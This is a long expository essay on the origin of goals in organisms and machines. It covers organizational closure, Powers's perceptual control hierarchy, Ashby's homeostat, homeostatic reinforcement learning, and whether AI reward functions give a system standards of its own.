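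López-Díaz and Gershenson use the word "agency" only when a system's own organization adjusts how the system interacts with its surroundings before a problem arises. In their view, returning to a safe state after a disturbance is enough for a goal but not for agency. Jonas did not separate the two, because he thought even the simplest metabolism involved a self with concerns.

### Flames, crystals and vesicles

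A candle flame seems to be a counterexample. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, and if this stops, the flame goes out. It is precarious and maintains itself, yet few people would say it has the goal of burning.

Defenders of this view reply that the flame does not maintain what organizes it. The wick carries wax to the flame, but the candle maker supplied the wick, and the flame cannot mend it if it breaks. López-Díaz and Gershenson apply the same test to a whirlpool, whose order depends on constraints that it neither produces nor repairs. Simondon made a similar point about crystals. A crystal growing in a solution uses up the conditions for its growth, while an organism keeps restoring the conditions for its own.

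Chemists have made systems that are harder to classify. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss an experiment by Katla and colleagues (2025) with small synthetic polymer sacs, called vesicles, that grow and reproduce. Populations of these vesicles may even show inherited variation. López-Díaz and Gershenson still place them below agency because they have not been shown to produce the structures a cell uses to sense its surroundings and respond. A virus on its own also falls short, because its host supplies most of what it needs to reproduce.

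The reply works for the candle, but it makes the boundary less sharp, because organisms also depend on things they do not produce. Humans cannot make vitamin C, and newborns cannot feed themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that closure is a matter of evidence about particular constraints. They propose that experimenters interrupt each constraint, see whether the system restores it, and report each result separately instead of giving a single verdict. A system could then count as closed in some respects and open in others. If having goals depends on closure, the question of whether a system has a goal of its own will have no yes-or-no answer for some systems.

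### Goals that shorten life

Organisms have many goals that do not serve their continued existence, so continued existence cannot be their only goal. People smoke, and some kill themselves. Animals under extreme stress injure themselves, and salmon die after swimming upriver to spawn. Nahas calls these "bad goals" and adds neutral ones, such as whistling.

Defenders have tried two replies. The first is that an activity can help survival indirectly. Play, for example, has no immediate use but may train an animal for later. This reply is plausible for play, but it fails for suicide. It also becomes harder to test as the supposed benefits get more remote, since almost any activity might help somehow.

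Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran proposed the second reply in 2017. They argue that a habit is itself a self-maintaining pattern. Each cigarette makes the next one more likely, so smoking sustains the habit even as it damages the body. The habit then has something like a goal, which can differ from the body's.

Nahas objects that this gives actions the wrong goals and the wrong owners. Someone who waves at a waiter is trying to get the waiter's attention, not to make it easier to wave next time. And if the self-maintaining pattern has the goal, the clearest example of purposeful action would be something like alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand acts against their will. In ordinary action the person has the goal. Both objections are strong, and the second is a particular problem because the theory's main attraction was that it identified an owner.

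Nahas distinguishes the conditions a system must meet before it can have goals from the content of those goals. A defender can use this distinction to retreat to a weaker claim. Perhaps only a being that must keep itself alive can care about anything, but it may care about other things more than its life. This claim allows for the smoker and the martyr, but it gives up part of the original theory. Self-maintenance would determine which systems can have targets of their own, while the particular targets, such as a smoker's preferred level of nicotine, would need another source.

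### Goals that begin with an agent

Nahas accepts Jonas's main conclusion, that a goal must originate in an agent, and uses it against every theory that models organisms on artefacts. A knife is for cutting because people made it or use it for cutting. Its purpose comes from theirs, so it cannot explain what it is for a person to have a purpose. Canguilhem had similarly reversed the comparison, arguing that early machines such as pulleys were plainly extensions of the human body. He argued that people forgot this only when they built machines that stored their own energy and could run with nobody touching them.

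This argument is convincing for knives, but it applies to torpedoes only if a torpedo's purpose is also borrowed. Defenders of the 1943 paper deny that it is, because they hold that a goal given from outside still counts as a goal.

Nahas also thinks that self-maintenance explains too little about norms, the standards by which an action succeeds or fails. The theory's supporters reason that an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and therefore ought to behave in those ways. The philosopher Luca Corti, whose criticism Nahas adopts, replies that this "must" only states a condition for continued existence. A hurricane must stay over warm water or die out, but it does not follow that it ought to stay there. Supporters would also have to show that the existence of a self-maintaining system has value, and the definition of closure does not show this.

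Corti's objection is weaker against the claim about targets. A cell's regulator holds sugar at a certain level whether or not the cell ought to survive, and the deaths of cells with very different levels can still help explain why the target is set there. But the objection leaves no grounds for saying that the cell has failed when the level drops, except by an observer's standard.

Nahas favours an alternative that starts from goals and does not try to derive them from anything simpler. On this "ecological" approach, biologists observe that organisms pursue goals, much as they observe other large-scale properties, and use the goals to explain the means. In William James's well-known illustration, iron filings attracted by a magnet will press for ever against a card in their way, whereas Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, will find a way over or around it. Romeo's goal explains why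 he climbs, because a different goal would have led him to do something else. Nahas adds that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, made up of many such activities that fit together over its life cycle. This definition covers the salmon, whose last journey is part of how salmon live even though it kills them.

Nahas acknowledges that this approach has the drawback of assuming what the theory of closure tried to explain. It also does not easily exclude machines. A self-driving car that finds a road closed will take another, and it would have taken different roads to a different destination. To deny that the destination is the car's own goal, Nahas has to say that the car is not an agent because it has no way of life. But a way of life consists of goal-directed activities, so this gives someone who thinks the car has goals no independent reason to change their mind.

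### Machines that maintain themselves

Canguilhem, writing in the mid-twentieth century, pointed out that machines need people to watch over them and repair them periodically, and that each is rigidly suited to its task, while an organ can often take over another's function. These facts about the machines he knew do not show that every possible machine must be like that, so they leave open whether an engineer could give a machine a target of its own by building one that maintains itself.

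López-Díaz and Gershenson say that closure does not depend on what a system is made of. An artificial system could count as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, depended on doing so, and anticipated what would happen to it. They call such constructions "neomachines" and regard xenobots, small moving bodies that scientists assemble from living cells, as a test case. The builders decide some of a xenobot's organization, but the cells also organize themselves. Whether a xenobot has goals of its own would depend on how much of its sensing and control it can repair or rebuild after damage.

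Most present attempts at self-maintenance fall well short. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a target that serves its own continued operation. But a designer chose the battery level at which it turns back, and the robot can't make a new battery when the old one wears out. Suppose a mining robot could also make and fit replacements for all its worn parts, including the tools it uses to make them. If closure is what matters, this robot would have a target of its own, namely whatever keeps the repairs going. It might still dig ore for its owners, just as a farm horse that eats for itself also ploughs for the farmer.

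Supporters of closure must therefore either call the mining robot alive or give up the claim that only living systems have targets of their own. They can keep the narrower claim that only self-producing systems do. Jonas might have resisted even this, because he thought that people recognize purposes through their own experience of being alive, and closure does not guarantee that the robot has any experience. In either version, the number of loops is irrelevant. A single cell can have a target of its own, but a thousand thermostats that set each other's dials do not if none of them helps keep the others in existence.

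### Reward functions and language models

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies this way of thinking to AI. Enactive views, which Varela helped to found, treat perception and thought as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself.

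| Kind of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It does not; training compares its outputs with correct answers | The people who supply the answers |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether stated conditions hold | The people who state them |
| Feedback control | It measures its distance from a target at each moment | The people who set the target or the cost function |
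| Reinforcement learning | It assesses whole courses of action, including delayed effects | The people who write the reward function |
| Intrinsic motivation | It generates reward internally, for instance when its predictions improve | Less rigidly fixed in advance |

Further down the table, evaluation becomes more a part of the system's own activity. A thermostat can register only how far the room is from 20 degrees now, whereas a reinforcement learner can give up reward now for more later. The last column changes much less. Even with intrinsic motivation, a designer has decided that better predictions should count as a reward, and the program's existence doesn't depend on how well it predicts. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no AI system yet has standards that arise from its own organization.

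They put language models in the first row because, they say, these models imitate human text and cannot evaluate their outputs without an external signal. That description is out of date. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and a model working as a coding agent can run the program it has written, find the error and correct it. These models belong further down the table for evaluation, but Rafiee and Sutton's criticism still applies to the source of the standard, because developers choose the rewards and users choose the tasks. López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion from biology. They grant that AI systems acquire impressive skills, but hold that success means nothing to the systems, which do not have to act to survive.

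Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest it could mean maintaining its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence. Each would give the machine different targets. A robot that protected its charge would stay near a power supply, while a program that protected its competence would practise the skills it was about to lose. Neither would meet the standard of closure. For example, practice does not build the computer that the program runs on.

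## Powers's hierarchy, in which each loop sets the target of the one below

Jonas traced an animal's goals to its bodily needs, but those needs don't explain why Mr Smith's goal on a particular afternoon is a newspaper. William Powers's perceptual control theory describes how such a goal might be connected to those needs. It holds that the nervous system contains a hierarchy of loops, each of which acts by setting the targets of the loops below it. People also inherit targets for the state of the body, such as a level of blood sugar. When the body misses those targets, a separate system rewires the hierarchy at random until the body meets them again.

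### Controlling what is sensed

Powers thought that animals control what they sense and vary their actions as needed to do so, whereas many psychologists of his time described behaviour as a response to stimuli. A driver on a windy road, for example, keeps the car in its lane by turning the wheel a little one way and then the other. As Powers points out in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers from 1960 to 1988, a driver who controlled the wheel's position instead would soon be in the ditch, because no single position keeps a car on the road for long.

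In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers uses "perception" to mean any signal in the nervous system that represents the current state of something, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

A higher loop has to move a muscle by changing the target of the loop that already controls it. If the higher loop pushed on the muscle directly, the lower loop would cancel the push like any other disturbance. Powers gives the example of a power-driven gun. Someone who leans on the barrel finds it as rigid as if it were set in concrete, but the operator can swing it about by turning a knob with two fingers, because the knob changes the target.

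Powers counts some 600 to 800 loops at the bottom of the human hierarchy, each of which controls the strain in one tendon. A sensor in the tendon sends a signal to the spinal cord, where nerve cells compare it with a target from the brain, and the difference drives the muscle. People produce all their visible behavior, from skating to playing the piano, by changing these targets. Each tendon loop's target is the weighted sum of signals from many loops above it.

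### Reaching for a glass

By 1988 Powers had arrived at eleven levels. The table lists them from the top down, each with an example from a dinner where a guest wants a drink of water.

| Level | What a loop at this level senses | At the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| System concept | A whole, such as a self, a science or a society | The sort of person the guest is |
| Principle | A general rule or standard | Moderation |
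| Program | A course of action with choices in it | If the glass is empty, pour; otherwise drink |
| Sequence | Things that happen in a set order | Reach, grasp, lift, drink |
| Category | A class of things | A glass, as opposed to a jug |
| Relationship | How things stand to one another | The distance from hand to glass |
| Event | A short, familiar happening | A reach |
| Transition | Motion or change | The speed of the hand |
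| Configuration | An arrangement | The bend of the arm |
| Sensation | A combination of simpler signals | A feeling of effort |
| Intensity | The strength of one signal | The strain in one tendon |

The sequence loop senses which stage the guest has reached. The next stage needs a hand on a glass, so the loop sets a target for the category loop, which distinguishes the glass from the jugs and bottles and in turn gives the relationship loop a target of zero distance between hand and glass. The relationship loop senses that distance but cannot move the hand, so it sets a reach as the target for the loop below, which sets a target for hand speed. If the target speed in centimetres per second is twice the distance in centimetres, a hand 30 cm from the glass has a target speed of 60 cm/s, which falls to 20 cm/s at 10 cm and to zero at the glass. The speed loops set targets for the bend of the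 arm, the arm-bend loops set targets for effort, and the effort loops set targets for the strain in each tendon, which is controlled by the only loops that move anything.

Different disturbances require corrections at different levels. If a neighbour jogs the guest's elbow, the tendon loops resist at once, and the targets above them can stay the same. If the host slides the glass away, the distance grows and the targets for speed, posture and effort change, but the guest still carries out the same sequence. If the glass turns out to be empty, the program changes the sequence.

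Powers orders the levels by dependence. The guest can bend the arm differently and still have a hand on the glass, but can't bring the hand to the glass without changing the bend of the arm. The upper levels are harder to picture as loops. In an example from 1960, a golfer realizes that a putter might work better if he used it like a billiard cue, but after a moment's thought he rejects the idea because the result would not be golf. His concept of the game works as a target, and the imagined shot would produce an error.

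Every target in the act of drinking except the highest therefore comes from the loop above. In the 1960 version of the theory, the lower loop keeps recordings of what it has sensed before, so experience supplies the values a target can take. The higher loop selects one of these recordings as the target, or sometimes combines several to get a new one. The same recordings could explain imagination. If the higher loop receives the recording in place of a real perception, its target is met even though the hand has not moved.

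### Evidence for the levels

Powers developed the 1960 version with the physicist R. K. Clark and the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland at a veterans' hospital in Chicago. Their paper, *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, describes demonstrations of the lower levels that need only two people. In the simplest, one person holds out an arm and the other pushes the hand sharply downwards. The arm springs back, and electrical recordings from the muscle show that the muscle is actively correcting the push.

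The next demonstration begins in the same way, but the first person has agreed to swing the arm down when they feel the push. The arm still springs up towards its old position before it swings down, and the person can't suppress this upward movement. Powers and his colleagues explain that a fast loop keeps correcting towards the old target until a slower loop above it supplies a new one.

A third demonstration adds a fingertip to aim at, which the second person moves four or five inches at the moment of the push. The first person's finger almost stops near where the fingertip had been, then makes a slower correction. In a fourth, one person follows the other's finger round a circle about once a second. When the leader stops suddenly, the follower carries on for nearly half a second, and practice does little to shorten this delay. If the leader switches between two circles according to a rule,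 the follower can learn the rule, but takes even longer to react when it changes.

The second demonstration is the best evidence for stacked targets, because the same muscles first return the arm to its old position and then move it away, as expected if the target changed partway through. The lengthening delays are weaker evidence, because people would also take longer to react to more complicated things if a single system had more work to do before it moved the arm.

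The evidence gets weaker quickly above these levels. Powers and his colleagues called their idea of the sixth and highest level "still rather vague" and had no demonstration of it. They had identified the levels largely by introspection, looking for kinds of perception that seemed self-evident, and hoped to test them later. The list grew from six levels in 1960 to eleven by 1988, and sequences, which had been below relationships, moved above them. Powers acknowledged that the number was approximate and that individuals probably organize their perceptions differently within each level. There could still be a hierarchy of some kind, but these revisions leave little reason to trust the exact order of the upper levels.

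### The tracking experiments

The most precise measurements behind the theory come from six experiments that Powers published in 1978, selected from dozens he had tried over three years. The participants were Powers himself and an unstated number of other practised people. Each person sat at a screen and used a handle to move a short bar of light up and down. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance, so the bar's position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The person could see the bar but not the disturbance. The disturbance was zero at the start of a run, so Powers could measure where the person chose to keep the bar. The disturbance then began, and a typical run lasted another minute.

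| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold the bar level with the middle of the screen | The bar typically strayed by about 2% of its full range, and the handle mirrored the disturbance |
| Hold the bar at some other height of the person's choice | The same, around the chosen height |
| Move the bar in a slow, regular rhythm | The bar kept roughly to its rhythm while the handle moved irregularly |
| Hold the bar still while the computer distorts the handle's effect | The handle's movements made up for the distortion |
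| Hold one of four bars still with a single handle that moves them all | The chosen bar stayed still and the other three wandered |
| Hold some other feature of the four bars constant | People kept two bars level with each other, or three in a straight line |

The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size, and Powers himself often reached 0.998 in the simpler tasks. The correlation between the controlled bar and either the handle or the disturbance was normally below 0.1. A stimulus-and-response account would predict the opposite, because people could see only the bar's movements and not the disturbance.

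The loop's gain explains this. Powers estimated it at 30 or more for most practised people, which is enough to cancel about 97% of a disturbance. Small irregularities in the hand's movement can easily hide the rest.

These correlations are weaker evidence about what happens inside the person than they seem. The bar's position is the handle's position plus the disturbance, so anyone who keeps the bar still, by any method, must move the handle opposite to the disturbance. Powers accepted this and presented his equations as a description of how a person relates to the surroundings, not of what the person contains. The correlations do show that people can hold a simple visual quantity steady with great accuracy when they cannot sense what is disturbing it.

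The choice of a height or a bar is more direct evidence of where the target comes from. The apparatus was the same whichever of the four bars a person controlled, and the handle moved all four the whole time, so something in the person, not the apparatus, determined which bar stayed still. Powers had asked for a steady bar, but the person had to adopt that request as a target. The experiments do not show how a person turns a request into a target, or why someone picks the second bar rather than the third.

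The experiments also cannot show how many levels people have. A simple simulated loop behaved as people did when the handle's effect was distorted, and Powers could tell a three-level model from a real person only by its first move. Nobody in the experiments controlled anything more abstract than an arrangement of bars or a regular rhythm, so the claim that people also control principles and system concepts rests on analogy.

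### What happens at the top

A loop that controls a system concept has no loop above it to set its target. In the 1960 paper, Powers and his colleagues attributed the highest targets either to noise in the nervous system or to a separate system that changes the hierarchy at random. They called the random changes reorganization.

The reorganizing system is itself a control system. It senses certain states of the body and compares them with its own targets. Powers and his colleagues reasoned that these targets must be inherited, because the system has to work before the person has learned anything. They must also be specific. Powers remarks that a target such as "survive" would be useless to a system with no language and no information about the outside world. It needs targets such as a certain body temperature or a certain amount of carbon dioxide in the blood. He named DNA as the source of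 these targets, "for lack of a better idea", and appealed to evolution to explain their values.

This system outputs a rate of change in the connections between nerve cells, rather than a target for another loop. The larger the error in the body's state, the faster the connections change. The system has no information about which changes would help. But if a change leads to behaviour that brings the body back to its targets, the error disappears, the changes stop, and the loops that exist at that moment remain.

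Suppose a small child's blood sugar is low, but the child's present loops keep it playing with bricks. The child's connections begin to change, and so does its behaviour. Eventually some new loop takes the child to the kitchen, where a parent feeds it. If this happens several times, the child may acquire a lasting target of being in the kitchen at certain hours. Another child with the same inherited target for blood sugar might instead acquire the target of getting a parent's attention.

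Powers's account differs from the usual account of learning by reward, in which good results strengthen the behaviour that led to them. In his, bad results set off changes and good results only end them. He compares the process to opening an unmarked door, where a person pulls or pushes for no particular reason and tries the other if the door stays shut.

In this theory, the regress of targets above Mr Smith's walk to the newspaper shop therefore ends in a target that no loop sets. Random change produced that target, and it has lasted because the loops it belongs to have kept his body close enough to its inherited targets. The inherited targets explain much less about what that target is. They rule out ways of living that leave him starved or frozen, but many targets pass that test, and the theory can explain which of them he has only by chance and personal history. A wish to retire at sixty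 may survive simply because it has never harmed his body enough to set off a change.

### Ashby's homeostat

The idea of reorganization came largely from Ross Ashby. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asks how a machine could learn to behave in ways that keep it intact. His main example is a kitten in front of a fire. At first the kitten may sniff at the flames or walk into them. Later it sits at a distance where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down. Its nervous system has somehow started to control skin temperature. Ashby wanted to explain this change without assuming that anything in the kitten knows which connections are right.

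He built a machine, the homeostat, to show that this was possible. It consists of four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angles of the magnets represent an animal's essential variables, and the machine is stable if the magnets return to the centre after a disturbance. Each box sends a current proportional to its magnet's angle through coils around the other three magnets, which turns them. The strength and direction of the currents determine whether a disturbance to one magnet dies away or grows until the magnets swing to their limits.

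A rotary switch in each box controls some of these strengths and directions. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the electrical values for the positions from a published table of random numbers so that he would not design the answers into the machine. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch in that box moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving at intervals until the magnet comes back.

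In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, which made the machine unstable. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before it stopped at a fourth that worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed it.

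Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ordinary autopilot wired backwards to the wing flaps will keep rolling an aircraft further over until it crashes. An ultrastable one would do the same at first, but the growing roll would make it start changing its connections, and it would keep changing them until it found a set that levelled the wings.

### Who set the limits

Ashby set the homeostat's target by choosing the angle at which the relay would close, and the machine cannot change that angle. It can find connections that nobody anticipated, but every search ends with the magnets near the centre.

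Ashby recognized this and worked out how to change such a machine's goal. Suppose a machine changes its connections until a certain reading stays between 0 and 10, and a device calculates that reading from an outside quantity, *a*, using the formula 5*a* − 20. The reading is within its limits only when *a* is between 4 and 6, so the machine will settle with *a* close to 5. If someone changes the formula to 5*a* + 5, it will settle with *a* close to 0. The machine searches just as blindly in both cases, and whoever controls the formula or the limits controls where it settles.

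Ashby also used the limits to train the homeostat to move its second magnet in the opposite direction to the first. Whenever the two moved in the same direction, he pushed a third magnet past its limit, which started the switches. After two such punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted and kept giving it. It acquired this behaviour because Ashby had made it a condition for keeping the third magnet within a limit that he had also chosen, though an observer who arrived after the training might take the behaviour for the machine's own goal.

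Ashby held that an animal's genes set the limits. He argued that for a species to be ultrastable, its genes must determine which variables are essential, and the rewiring must begin before those variables reach a fatal level. The genes need not specify the connections, and in a large brain they could not, because there are far too few genes. Powers adopted this division of labour but gave each essential variable a single target value instead of a range. He thought that experiments might one day show which version was right.

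### Can random change work fast enough?

A brain has vastly more possible connections than the homeostat, and trying them at random might take longer than a lifetime. Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, admits that for about twenty years he and others assumed the process would somehow be efficient enough. He found a better method in research from 1980 on the bacterium *E. coli*, which cannot steer. It swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. But it tumbles at once if the concentration of food is falling, and delays the next tumble if it is rising. It therefore spends most of its time swimming towards food.

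Reorganization could work the same way. Each connection in a loop would keep changing at a steady rate, some growing stronger and others weaker, as long as the error was shrinking. When the error began to grow, the rates would change to new random values. In one model with only two quantities to adjust, Powers found this method 50 to 70 times more efficient than jumping from one random setting to another, and the advantage grew rapidly as he added more quantities.

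He tested the method on a simulated arm with 14 loops, one for each joint angle. At the start, every loop's output moved all 14 joints, making 196 connections, and the loops interfered with one another. Each loop then adjusted its 14 connections according to whether its error was growing or shrinking. By the end, most of the connections to other joints had disappeared, and each loop controlled its own joint without disturbing the rest.

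The simulation removes much of the worry about speed, at least on this scale. It does not show a system acquiring new goals, because Powers had decided in advance what each loop would control and the loops learned only how to control it. He suggests that new levels may form when the highest existing loops can no longer maintain control and spare nerve cells begin to organize themselves above them, but he describes no simulation of this. That step matters most for the source of targets, because a creature that controls only its posture and food supply would have to start controlling principles.

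The 2009 version also changes how the inherited targets affect the hierarchy. In the 1960 theory, an error in the state of the body could set off changes anywhere in the hierarchy, even in loops that were working well. Powers now proposed that a loop reorganizes only in response to its own lasting error. If the body cannot keep up its blood sugar, higher loops sense the shortage as hunger and look for food. If they fail to find it, they too have a lasting error and begin to reorganize. The body's needs therefore act on the hierarchy from the bottom up, one level at a time, and the top loops change only when a lasting error reaches them.

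### Explanation or redescription

The psychologist Hayne Reese complained in *Science* in 1973 that Powers's model represents behaviour without explaining it. He argued that if organisms determine their own behaviour, its variety must come from variety in their targets, but Powers specified the source of targets only at the highest level, where he took them to be inherited. This objection is serious because if theorists can supply a target for any behaviour after the event, the theory predicts nothing. They could say that a guest who drinks had a target of drinking, and that a guest who leaves the glass alone had a target of leaving it alone.

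Powers replied that an experimenter can find the target without inferring it from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The experimenter disturbs the quantity that a person seems to be controlling and looks for the value at which the person stops resisting. "There is nothing metaphysical or conjectural about this process," he wrote. The experimenter can then use the measured value to predict what the person will do in new conditions.

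Powers used the idea of a target to predict behavior in a standard animal experiment, in which a rat gets one food pellet for a set number of lever presses. Suppose the rat earns two pellets a minute when each requires 10 presses, so that it presses 20 times a minute. If two pellets a minute is its target, it should press 40 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If the requirement stays at 10 and the experimenter adds one free pellet every two minutes, the rat should slow to 15 presses a minute, and if two free pellets arrive every minute, it should stop. All these predictions follow from one measurement, and any of them could prove false. Powers reported that they agreed with what experimenters had generally observed, though he expected the effort of pressing to interfere when the number of presses required was extreme.

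This is a good answer for a target that stays the same long enough to measure, but it answers less of Reese's complaint about where targets come from. In Powers's theory, the targets in the middle of the hierarchy come from the loops above, but they change from moment to moment. To predict them, an experimenter would have to identify the higher loop, measure its target, and show that disturbing what it senses changes the targets below in the expected way. None of the six tracking experiments included such a test.

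In his reply, Powers lists things that a walking man might be doing: tensing his leg muscles, going to buy a paper, earning a living for his family or maintaining his self-respect. An experimenter could test whether he is going to buy a paper by closing the shop and seeing whether he goes on to another. It is much harder to think of a disturbance to his self-respect that would predictably affect where he walks.

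## The view that evolution and reward supply the targets

Powers traced the body's targets to DNA and a person's other goals to random rewiring. On a rival view, the body's targets are still inherited, but the other goals come from learning from reward. Natural selection gives an animal targets for a few states of its body, such as its temperature and the amount of water in its blood. Whatever moves the body towards those targets is rewarding, and the animal comes to want the things and actions that have led to reward. On this view, Mr Smith wants money because it has brought him meals and warm rooms, and he wants the newspaper because of the money.

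Theories of reinforcement learning explain how a learner gets better at obtaining reward, but they usually take the reward for granted. An engineer who trains a program writes its reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, but nobody writes one for a rat. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked to evolution for the source of an animal's reward function. They judged a reward function by the fitness, or reproductive success, of an animal that learns from it.

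### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this view a mathematical form. They started from the work of Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. In their model, drive is a kind of distance between the present state of the body and its targets:

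D = (|t1 − h1|^n + |t2 − h2|^n + …)^(1/m)

Here h1 is the current value of one bodily quantity and t1 is its target, h2 and t2 are the same for another quantity, and so on. The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its targets. Keramati and Gutkin require m to be greater than 1 and n to be greater than m. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

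reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal regulates only water and temperature, with n = 4 and m = 2, and a drink adds one unit of water.

| Water shortage | Degrees too cold | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for the drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same drink is five times as rewarding to the very thirsty animal as to the slightly thirsty one, and an animal that has had enough water finds the drink unpleasant. Being cold makes the drink less rewarding to an animal that is just as thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect of cold with experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

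The model also predicts that animals will be cautious. To the animal with a shortage of 3, one unit of water is worth 5 and two units are worth 8. An even chance of two units or nothing is therefore worth only 4 on average, so the animal prefers the certain single unit. But these results depend on the choice of exponents. If m were 1, cold would have no effect on the value of a drink. The formula fits several known patterns at once, but it would have stronger support if it had predicted them.

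Keramati and Gutkin also proved that seeking reward and staying near the targets can amount to the same thing. The learner has to discount the future, which means that it multiplies the value of each later step by a number γ between 0 and 1. For any path that ends at the targets,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

The starting drive is fixed, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least drive along the way. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the animal starts with a drive of 9. If its drive falls to 4 and then to 0, its discounted reward is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. If its drive first rises to 16 and then falls to 0, the total is −7 + 0.9 × 16 = 7.4. Without discounting, both totals would be 9, and the animal would be indifferent between drinking now and getting much thirstier first.

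In this model, a target determines which outcomes are rewarding, and the animal learns which actions produce them, so the target doesn't have to trigger a particular correction as it does in a thermostat. But the targets are still given numbers in the formula. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating them and the exponents as free parameters that evolution has adjusted.

### Acting before there is an error

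Alcohol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol. The rats' temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop had faded by the eighth. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue, while their temperature was still on target.

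A plain thermostat would do nothing until the temperature fell. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to warm up beforehand because doing so, though slightly punishing in itself, prevented a larger deviation later.

Another experiment shows that reward can come before the body recovers. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then switched to a yellow key, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Animals that got the water by mouth learned to peck the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. The others never learned to peck it, although water in the stomach satisfies thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates the coming fall in drive from taste and similar sensations.

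Such estimates can be wrong, as when an animal works for saccharin, which contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for eating it. If drive is the square of the energy shortage and each portion supplies K units of energy, the animal eats as though its target were T/(2K) higher. With a bonus of 4 and portions that supply 1 unit each, its energy settles around a value 2 units above the inherited target. An experimenter using Powers's test for a target would measure this higher value instead of the inherited one.

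The model also differs from simpler feedback models in its prediction of what an animal does when a lever that has been delivering 1 gram of food starts to deliver 0.125 grams. In the simpler models, the animal begins pressing faster at a new steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin predict a short burst of even faster pressing first, because the animal waits as long as usual before its next press, gets less food than it expected and has to make up the shortage.

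Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review later work and add cases in which an animal has to move away from one target to reach another. During an infection, a higher body temperature helps the immune system return to its normal state, so a learner that minimizes its total drive over a long period will accept the higher temperature. On this account, the target temperature can stay the same while the fever takes the body away from it temporarily, whereas Canguilhem's followers would call the fever a new set point. The same reasoning explains why simulated animals rewarded only for the state of their bodies learned to move around, since they could not feed themselves by staying still.

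The review also cites evidence that the brain connects bodily needs to reward in roughly this way. Cells that track hunger and thirst influence the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Grove and colleagues found in 2022 that mice can learn to prefer a fluid because it rehydrates them, not only because of its taste. So the body's recovery after drinking can correct an initial estimate of the fluid's value based on taste.

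It is less clear how far the model extends beyond the body. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals, which then act as set points for money. This would give Mr Smith a target for his savings, but it assumes he can set one, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Keramati and Gutkin have a better explanation. Money predicts food and warmth, so it acquires value through learning, as a light does if it regularly comes on before a meal. In that case Mr Smith can want money without a separate target for it.

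### Innate drives and learned values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, gives a similar account with more anatomy and less mathematics. In *Re SMTM* (2025), he replies to the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, which describes the mind as a collection of feedback loops, called governors, that vote directly for actions. Byrnes agrees that the governors exist and places them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain. But he thinks they influence voluntary action indirectly, by contributing to a reward signal. The rest of the brain uses that signal to learn a value function, which estimates how good or bad a plan's consequences will be.

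The bladder is Byrnes's main example. Receptors in its wall signal how far it has stretched. A governor responds by triggering reflexes, drawing attention, and producing a conscious feeling that is unpleasant to have and pleasant to relieve. The reflexes are innate, but the person has to learn where the toilets are.

Suppose someone turns down a glass of water before a long bus journey so that they won't need a toilet on the way. Their bladder is empty, so the bladder loop has no error to correct. If they are slightly thirsty, only the thirst loop has an error, and correcting it would mean drinking. On Byrnes's account, the person predicts that drinking would make the journey uncomfortable, and because similar discomfort has been unpleasant before, they give the plan to drink a lower value than the plan to wait.

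A defender of voting governors could reply that the bladder loop votes on its predicted error. This would work, but the loop would need information about buses, and every other loop would need similar information of its own. A simpler account is that all the drives share one model of the world. Byrnes adds that people know many things, such as how to spell, that do not belong to any particular governor.

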